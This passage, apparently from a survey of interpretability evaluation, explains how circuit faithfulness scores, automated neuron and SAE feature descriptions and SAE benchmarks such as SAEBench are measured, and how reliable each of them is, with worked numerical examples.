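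A wrong hypothesis can still pass. The procedure uses only how a hypothesis groups inputs, and "greater than 3" groups them exactly as "3 or less" does. A vague hypothesis also passes easily, because it permits few replacements. Redwood Research therefore suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while checking performance. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

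### How the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers choose which kind of ablation to use, whether to ablate whole heads or single connections between them, whether to ablate at every word or only at some, and how to turn the results into one number.

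Miller and colleagues then retested the Mary and John circuit under different choices. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the typical score well above 100%, even though this version best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than averages did, and ablating at every word also lowered scores. Some combinations produced scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured John.

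The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If we average first and then divide, the circuit scores 2.5/2.5, or 100%. If we divide first, the sentences score 75% and 200%, and the average is 137.5%. On real sentences, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well.

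Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer made with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into a model's weights. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. On the Mary and John sentence, zero ablation likewise tests for everything the model needs, including the parts that determine that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation preserves that information and tests only for the parts that pick the right name. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers report which ablation they used.

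Two years later, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the faithfulness score at least ranks circuits correctly. The ranking matters because finding circuits by hand takes so much effort that researchers increasingly use search programs, which rely on faithfulness to decide what to keep. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's next-token probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts they measured behaviour, usually as the share of cases where the circuit and the model gave the same answer. They call it misranking when the circuit that does worse on behaviour gets the higher faithfulness score.

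They first took published circuits and replaced some of their parts, from a single one up to 75%, with parts from outside the circuit. One of these circuits completes year ranges, where the model has to follow "from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. For this task, the score misranked 4.4% of the pairs of altered circuits with resampling and 53.4% with zeros, which is about as bad as random guessing. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score did about 26 percentage points worse on behaviour. But when Geng and colleagues compared the published Mary and John circuit with altered versions of it, zeros misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while averages misranked 33.9%.

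Next they ran four search programs on four tasks in pretrained models. Even with resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by the same program, depending on the program. These errors were usually small. The higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair lost an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points of behaviour, or a handful of answers in 100 test prompts. Some reversals probably come from how the prompts happened to be split between sets. Others may arise because the two measures differ, since a tiny shift in probability can change an answer and a large one may not. These figures suggest that faithfulness cannot show which of two closely matched circuits is better. The result with zeros is more worrying because much worse circuits often scored higher.

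Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking of circuits to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive input from the parts outside it, and ablation changes that input. A circuit that happens to work with the altered input can then outscore a better circuit that does not. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on new prompts. They restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits and left the circuits themselves unchanged. This corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the places where outside signals enter was enough.

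This is good evidence that the altered input contributes to the errors, though the search allowed as many as 50 attempts per pair. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so the procedure does not provide a better score.

To measure a circuit's behaviour, Geng and colleagues also had to ablate the rest of the model, and they always did this by resampling. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows how far the results of zeroing and resampling differ, and a researcher who trusted zeroing could take it as evidence against resampling. Tests on ten small models with known circuits give some support for resampling, since the correct circuit reproduced at least 97% of the model's answers. But a published circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced only 34%, and several of the search programs found circuits that did slightly better.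 Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

### Benchmarks with known or shared answers

The ten small models came from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection built to get around this difficulty. If researchers put a circuit into a model themselves, they can check whether a method finds it. Tracr can build such models, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of models trained in the ordinary way. Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They based 85 on short programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

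They assigned each step of the intended circuit to a part of the new model. During training, they repeatedly copied a part's activation from one input to another, made the same change in the intended circuit, and penalised the model if the two outputs differed. With this penalty alone, parts outside the circuit could still affect the output, so they also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any resulting change. They trained the model until it passed both checks every time on a separate set of inputs.

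They compared programs that search for circuits on 16 of these models. ACDC, which ablates connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat an older method that learns which heads to switch off. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. A faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version based on integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

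Gupta and colleagues regard the collection as a minimum standard, and hold that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on large models. This may be too strict on methods that use gradients. Such a method could fail simply because the gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because the models were trained to perfection. Success is also limited evidence, because each model performs only one task. The researchers also suggest that the intended circuits, which serve as the known answers, may not be entirely true, because parts outside them affected the output under zero ablation. However, they point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

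MIB instead tests every method on the same tasks and models, with the same ablations. Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They used four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Part of the test data is private, so nobody can tune a method to it.

Mueller and colleagues judge each circuit-finding method by ten circuits of different sizes. The method ranks all the model's connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of them. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance between these faithfulness values and a perfect 1, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model with a built-in Mary and John circuit. The score for that test is the chance that a method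 ranks a connection from the built-in circuit above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Easier science questions, Llama-3.1 (lower is better) | Built-in circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
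| Ablating each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, connections | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Gradient estimate, whole heads and layers | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best overall. All the methods in the table beat the random ranking on faithfulness, a kind of negative control that many of the metrics in the previous section lacked. But the more faithful methods did not always recover the true circuit better. Ablating each connection in turn gave the best result on GPT-2 Small but did worse than guessing on the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. It also measures each connection alone, which may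 not predict the effect of ablating many at once.

The benchmark's other half tests claims about what a group of activations represents. One hypothesis is that a model adds numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 involves a carry, while 30 + 47 does not. If researchers have found the activations that store the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is how often the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. This kind of test belongs to causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger (2025) uses to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in common terms.

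The best method here, distributed alignment search, is trained on the hypothesis itself to learn which directions in the activations to copy. On the easier science questions with Gemma-2, it changed the answer as predicted 88% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for selecting single neurons and 70% for selecting SAE features. Across the whole benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons. For the carry in addition, even the best method averaged 54% on Llama-3.1 and 31% on Gemma-2. Either it missed the right activations, or these models do not add the way the hypothesis describes.

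### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even if all these tests worked perfectly, more than one explanation could pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

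A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps, so they are incompatible accounts of what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical step that fits its activations, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that respond to swapped activations as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to match them to the network.

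Méloux and colleagues' test required only that a circuit produce the right outputs. Some of the 85 circuits that passed may differ only in unnecessary components, which a minimality test would remove. However, they report that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one candidate.

The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of explanations by the first route from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network was trained on more logical functions at once, up to about four. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues concede that their networks are very unlike language models, but argue that anyone who expects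 the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

Whether this matters depends on what the circuit is for. If it is only a tool for predicting or changing a model's behaviour, any circuit that works is good enough. Physicists likewise don't have to choose between two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know how the model will act in unusual situations, because two circuits for a language model may agree on every tested sentence and differ on an untested one. This can't happen with XOR, because all four of its possible inputs can be tested.

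### What a high score allows us to conclude

Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.86 on the Mary and John sentences under mean ablation, where averages over sentences with three different names replace everything outside the circuit. This would mean that, on sentences built from these templates, the circuit recovers 86% of the logit difference that ablating everything removes. If random circuits of the same size score far lower, it would also be fair to say that the circuit contains much of what the model needs to choose between the names. The score does not justify calling it *the* circuit for the task, or show whether the labels on its heads are right.

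Another test is to predict new behavior from the circuit. If GPT-2 Small picks the name that occurs only once, repeating both names should cause more mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This result supports the claim that the unmodified model detects repeated names. It is weaker evidence for the specific 26 heads in the circuit, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

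## Scoring features and their descriptions

Wang and colleagues could examine the 26 heads of their circuit one by one, but nobody can do that for every neuron in a model, or for the tens of thousands of features an SAE may have. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Researchers call this automated interpretation.

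First, GPT-4 receives a few texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description such as "French words". Then a language model receives the description and some other texts, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. This step is called simulation. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

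Suppose the text is "He said bonjour then merci again", and we want to compare two descriptions of the same neuron:

| | He | said | bonjour | then | merci | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Predicted from "French words" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words of thanks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If *a* stands for the real activations, *p* for the predictions, and a bar for an average, the correlation is

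*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

For "French words", the real and predicted activations both average 2. The real activations differ from that average by −2, −2, 6, −2, 2 and −2, and the predictions by −2, −2, 4, −2, 4 and −2. The products of each pair of differences add up to 48. The squared differences add up to 56 for the real activations and 48 for the predictions, so *r* = 48/√(56 × 48) ≈ 0.93. For "words of thanks", the same calculation gives 12/√(56 × 30) ≈ 0.29. A perfect description would score 1, and a useless one about 0. Doubling all the predictions would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

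The score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron fires, not what the neuron does to the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the method, that the correlation is a substitute for a more demanding ablation test. They also note that the examples come from the top 20 of 50,000 texts, so a description is based on a tiny and unusual part of the neuron's behaviour.

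Most of the descriptions scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them. More capable models wrote better descriptions, though even GPT-4's were worse than people's.

People can also score descriptions, but this is expensive and not especially accurate. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) planned a study with three crowd workers and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per description. The expected error in the correlation was still 20–25%. At that price, scoring one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

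### What a high score can hide

About 1,700 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 of these neurons in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words or phrases. They also searched a large collection of texts for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the description.

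Here precision is the share of examples fitting the description on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the description. Gurnee and colleagues used the neuron to predict the language, so their precision corresponds to recall here, and vice versa. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

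These descriptions are much better than descriptions paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of zero. But a user who relied on one of them would often be wrong, even though they came from the best 0.6%. The original score didn't help identify the more accurate ones, because its correlation with F1 was −0.1 among these 300 descriptions. They had all scored between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still be useful over its full range.

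Huang and colleagues show with an example how a high score can hide so many errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. Bills and colleagues' score uses ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five at random. The first five all contain "2000", which the description predicts correctly. The error can come to light only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share *q* of all texts does, the chance of this is

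1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*

With *q* at 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the faulty description gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

EleutherAI, a research group that also scores descriptions automatically, gives a similar example. A feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. Because "stop after don't" misses the cases with "won't", it has high precision but low recall. EleutherAI points out that simulation favours recall. Few random texts contain "stop", so the broad description rarely makes a wrong prediction.

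Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their descriptions suggested. For example, a neuron described as representing years might help the model complete "The year after 2000 is". They copied the neuron's activation from a sentence with a different year into this one and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had these effects.

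This is a hard test for a single neuron, because a model may spread a concept over many of them. This model seems to do so, since F1 rose to 0.73 with a probe trained on the 16 neurons whose descriptions were most similar to a given description. But a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so the descriptions helped little in finding the right neurons.

Some of the errors may come from the ambiguity of language. For instance, "years between 2000 and 2003" could include or exclude 2003. Huang and colleagues decided that it includes 2003, and they remark that explanations often need further explanation.

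### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. Three newer scores ask easier questions.

In **detection**, a language model reads a feature's description and a set of texts, then decides which texts activate the feature. The score is the chance that the model rates a random activating text above a random non-activating one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

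**Fuzzing** is the marked-word test that Heap and colleagues used on trained and random networks. For a French feature, "He said «bonjour»" is marked correctly and "He «said» bonjour" is marked incorrectly. Fuzzing uses the same scale as detection.

**Purity** starts from the feature instead. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the description, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the researchers drop the texts rated 1. They then rank the remaining texts by how strongly the feature fires on them, and check whether those that express the concept come first. Suppose the first and third of four ranked texts express the concept. The share of texts so far that express it is 1/1 at the first text and 2/3 at the third. Purity is the average of these two shares, 0.83. It would be 1 if the two texts had ranked first and second.

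Detection has the same weakness as simulation when the non-activating texts are random. If the test set contains ten French sentences and ten random English ones, the descriptions "French" and "any foreign language" would both score 1. Adding ten Italian sentences would show which description is correct. Purity can catch some cases that detection misses, because Italian texts would rank high if the feature fired strongly on them as well as on French. But this also requires some Italian texts in the set.

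### Reliability, validity and discriminability

A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when someone steps on it twice. It is valid if the weight is right. It can discriminate if it shows the difference between 70 and 71 kilograms. A scale stuck at 70 is reliable, but it is not valid and cannot discriminate.

A score for features is reliable if it stays the same when researchers repeat the procedure with only changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed. It is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure, such as how well a description fits the feature or how many of the model's real features an SAE has found. It discriminates if the score gap between better and worse SAEs is larger than the noise. Huang and colleagues questioned the validity of the simulation score, and the comparisons with random networks raise doubts about whether several scores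 can discriminate at all. Two studies from 2026 examined reliability closely.

### How much the score depends on the procedure

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They used all four scores, with Gemini Flash, a small Google model, as the scorer throughout. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time:

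- the collection of texts, which was the Pile (a mixture of mostly web text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code
- the sample, with five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with the original description and three paraphrases

For comparison, they also scored three types of SAE with everything else fixed. Each test covered between 100 and 267 features.

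To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature))

Suppose the features' true scores have a variance of 0.03, and repeating the procedure adds a variance of 0.01 to each feature's score. The ICC is then 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They call values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and lower values poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ at least as much as the scores of different features.

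The results for Pythia and Apertus, in that order, were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

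Paraphrasing a description makes little difference to simulation and detection scores, as one would hope, but it affects fuzzing a lot. Drawing a new sample has a large effect on all four scores. In three of the five draws, Gemini Flash described one Pythia feature in the same words, as "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", yet the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the descriptions were identical, the difference must have come from the scoring, and researchers can't check reliability by comparing descriptions.

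The ranking of features also changed between draws. In both models, the ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as two random lists of ten would, which is 0.4 features on average for about 240 features. Fuzzing did better, with an overlap of five to six times chance, but that is still only about two features out of ten. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from one draw would pick mostly different ones from the next.

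Some of the low values have less troubling explanations. A feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it responds to something that only one of them contains, in which case the difference would come from the feature itself. Van der Ben and colleagues answer that the scores disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. For detection, the ICC may be low because the features are too alike for such a short test to separate. Each score rested on 20 texts, so one wrong answer changed it by 0.05, about as much as the features differed from one another within a draw.

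The simulation scores also varied oddly between draws. On Pythia, the average score over all the features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. If the features' scores varied independently, an average over 239 of them would move by only about 0.02. Something must have raised or lowered the scores of a whole draw together, and van der Ben and colleagues do not identify it. Their prompt also asks for one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues predicted a number for every token. Simulation may therefore be more reliable in its original form than it was here.

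Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance in scores. The type of SAE contributed 0–3% in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. It contributed 15% for detection on Apertus, where one type averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62. The four procedural choices accounted for the rest. The sample contributed most for simulation and purity, at 47–63%, and the collection of texts contributed most for detection, at 46–60%.

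These shares depend on what the researchers chose to vary. If they had used four kinds of web page instead of a range from web pages to computer code, the share for the texts would probably have been smaller. The share for the type of SAE may be small because the three types are about equally easy to describe. Still, because that share is small, when two papers use different texts or samples and report different scores for two SAEs, the difference is more likely to come from the procedure than from the SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the texts, the sampling, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

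### An audit of SAEBench

Developers of new SAEs usually compare them on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each metric five times, with different random seeds, on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which had about 65,000 features.

| Metric | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
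|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | How well a few features identify a property such as language or profession, on 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | The same on 113 datasets, with more careful fitting | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | How well descriptions of 1,000 random features predict which texts activate them | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | Whether editing features changes one fact about something and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
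| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 features | Whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 10 features | Whether deleting features harms one classifier and spares similar ones | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for us to be 95% confident that repeat noise did not cause the gap. It is the standard deviation over the five runs multiplied by 3.93, which is the product of √2, to allow for noise in both scores, and 2.78, to allow for estimating the noise from only five runs. If two SAEs score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes, the gap is too small to tell which is better. For TPP, the gap would have to be larger than the average score.

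SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a bias. For example, if every doctor in its training data is male, the classifier may rely on gender to recognise doctors and do badly on data where gender and profession are unrelated. Researchers delete the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on that data improves. Suppose the biased classifier scores 60% and a classifier without the bias would score 90%. If the deletion raises accuracy to 75%, it has closed half the gap, so the SCR score is 0.5.

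TPP uses one classifier for each of four professions. Researchers delete the features that matter most to one classifier, such as the one for nurses. If that classifier's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the other three falls by an average of 5, the score is the difference, 0.15.

RAVEL tests edits to a language model's knowledge, much like the causal-editing test in which Korznikov and colleagues tried to make a model place Paris in Japan. It measures how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, then averages the two scores. Each score varied by about 0.02 between runs, but the average varied by only 0.001, so the runs that changed more of the intended facts must also have damaged more of the others.

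### Testing the metrics where the features are known

A metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore tested some of the metrics on SynthSAEBench, which produces artificial activations from 16,384 known features. About two thirds of these features are arranged in trees, where a feature can fire only when its parent does and never at the same time as its siblings. A few features are common and most are rare. These properties make the data more realistic than Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, in which all features occurred independently.

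Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, of five types and at seven levels of sparsity. Each had room for 4,096 features, so he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. He calculated a true score for each SAE by matching its directions to the real features as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. Then he used a rank correlation to check whether each metric ranked the SAEs in the same order as the true score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

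Sparse probing with 16 features did reasonably well. Its rank correlation with the true scores was 0.49 when the property was one of the 4,096 common features, and 0.87 when it was a combination of them. As a negative control, Chanin also tested properties that depended on rarer features, which the SAEs should not have learned, and found correlations close to zero or slightly negative. However, almost every SAE identified the single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the true scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric can therefore do little to distinguish one good SAE from a better one.

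When TPP deleted ten features, its ranking of the SAEs was unrelated to the true ranking (rank correlation −0.03). SCR did better with ten features (0.65), but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the real features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When SCR deleted 500 features, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Across three variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation at ten features ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs, but a user can't know which variant a real language model resembles.

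Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL this way. Artificial features have no meaning to describe in words, and RAVEL needs a language model to edit. Scores for descriptions therefore have no comparable check against known answers.

He ran another control on all six metrics by shuffling the directions of the features in a real SAE. Each feature still fired on the same texts but now had another feature's direction, so the SAE no longer described the model's activations. Shuffling did not affect the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes or autointerp, because these metrics depend only on when a feature fires. Both versions scored 0.790 on autointerp. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. A fully random SAE scored lower than the real one on all six metrics, although it still reached 0.69 on autointerp.

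### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs of two types on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma-2-2B, and scored them at 28 points during training. Most metrics rose, but SCR and TPP both fell when set to delete 500 features. When set to delete ten, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR still fell for two. A developer using SCR at its usual setting could therefore conclude that training was making the SAE worse.

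This alone does not prove the metrics wrong, because training optimizes an SAE for accurate and sparse reconstruction, which can improve while something else gets worse. But TPP rises or falls depending on how many features it deletes, so it can't be a simple measure of quality. Together with the results on artificial data, this is a good reason to follow Chanin's advice and avoid both metrics.

To see which metrics could distinguish the four SAEs, Chanin compared the spread in their scores with the random movement of each SAE's score during training. The spread was 14 times the movement for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 times for sae-probes, and only 1.8 times for autointerp.

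Reconstruction error, the squared difference that SAE training minimises, needs no descriptions, datasets or second language model, and it separates SAEs better than any other metric in SAEBench. But it's only meaningful at a given level of sparsity. An SAE has more features than its input has numbers, so without pressure to be sparse it could learn to copy the input. The Stanford notes *Methodological disaster zone* point out that this would not help anyone interpret the model. Korznikov and colleagues found that even with the right sparsity, an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features. Reconstruction error is therefore reliable and discriminating, but its validity as a measure of interpretability is weak.

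Researchers also feed the reconstruction back into the language model and report how much of the model's performance is preserved. This score can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the model's loss is 2 normally, 12 when researchers ablate the whole layer, and 3 with the reconstruction. The SAE has "recovered" (12 − 3)/(12 − 2), or 90%, of the loss. But a rise from 2 to 3 is severe, since the losses of two language models of very different sizes can differ by less.

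### Steady averages and unsteady features

Van der Ben and colleagues found that feature scores vary widely from one sample to the next. Chanin found that autointerp, which resembles detection, varies by only 0.5% between runs. Both can be true, because Chanin's figure is an average over 1,000 features.

If two features score 0.8 and 0.4 in one run and 0.4 and 0.8 in the next, the average stays at 0.6 but their ranking reverses. When each score has an independent error of size *s*, the average over *n* features has an error of *s*/√*n*, so the errors largely cancel out over many features. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features each time, the average varied by 0.002. Independent errors of about 0.06 per feature would produce that variation, since 0.06/√1000 ≈ 0.002. An error of 0.06 is as large as the typical difference between features in van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores.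 Their average detection scores on Pythia were also steady, between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, even though the ICC was only 0.18.

Scoring more features reduces only independent errors. It does not help when a whole draw scores high or low, as in their simulation results, or when a choice such as the texts or the explainer affects every feature in the same direction. Chanin kept these choices the same and changed only the seed, so his small error applies to researchers who use an identical procedure.

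### Which comparisons the scores support

Current metrics can distinguish very different SAEs if the same team scores them with the same texts, explainer and scorer. In Chanin's comparison of two types of SAE at two levels of sparsity, the metrics mostly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Reconstruction error and sae-probes are the best choices for such comparisons. RAVEL is worth adding because sae-probes can't detect wrong directions, but SAEBench's version of RAVEL runs only on Gemma-2-2B.

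They are much less useful for small improvements, which is what most new SAE designs offer. Chanin trained four close variants of one type, each with three different seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants: four basic measures (three of them of reconstruction), two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's combined score. The average rank correlation between metrics dropped to 0.08, so a developer could find a metric to support almost any of the four. The smallest reliable differences in the table don't account for variation between training runs, because they cover only repeated scoring of one SAE. If a new design beats an old one by 0.02 on autointerp, the gap exceeds the 0.016 needed to show that these two SAEs differ, but training both again might still reverse it.

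Autointerp scores from different papers are comparable only if the procedures match. For the same SAE on Pythia, scores averaged 0.69 on computer code and 0.66 on the Pile. An SAE that scores 0.70 on detection in one paper may therefore be no easier to describe than one that scores 0.65 in another, if the first paper used code and the second used the Pile.

For individual features, a score from a single sample is close to useless as a ranking, but repetition can help. By a standard formula, the average of *m* samples has a reliability of

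*m* × ICC / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

Detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18, so reaching 0.75 would take about 14 samples per feature. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, it would take about 39. Simulation as van der Ben and colleagues ran it had an ICC of about zero, so no number of samples would be enough. Even a reliable ranking would not show that the top descriptions are true. Someone who wants to act on the description of a particular feature has to test it as Huang and colleagues did, with examples that fit the description, words that activate the feature but don't fit the description, and an intervention on the model.

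## Whether an explanation helps a person

A description of a neuron or a prediction can be true and still not help the person who reads it. One way to check is to measure simulatability, which is whether people predict a model's outputs better if they have seen explanations of it. Suppose a bank's model approves or refuses loans. One group studies 20 of its decisions and then predicts 60% of its decisions on new applications correctly. A second group sees the same 20 decisions with explanations and gets 72% right, so the explanations have taught that group something about the model.

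*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do if the input is changed, for example if the same applicant had a higher income.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turn forward simulation into a score:

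utility = share predicted correctly after training with explanations / share predicted correctly after training without them

For the bank, this is 0.72/0.60 = 1.2. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means they did harm.

### A fair test

A useless explanation can do well in a poorly designed experiment if it reveals the answer. In forward simulation, people try to predict a model's output. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees LIME's output for a test case can read off the model's answer. People should instead learn from explanations of one set of cases and be tested on other cases without explanations.

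People can also predict a model's output well by knowing the subject. If a model labels 80% of film reviews correctly, someone who ignores the model and gives the true label will match the model's label 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal prevent this by choosing test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them.

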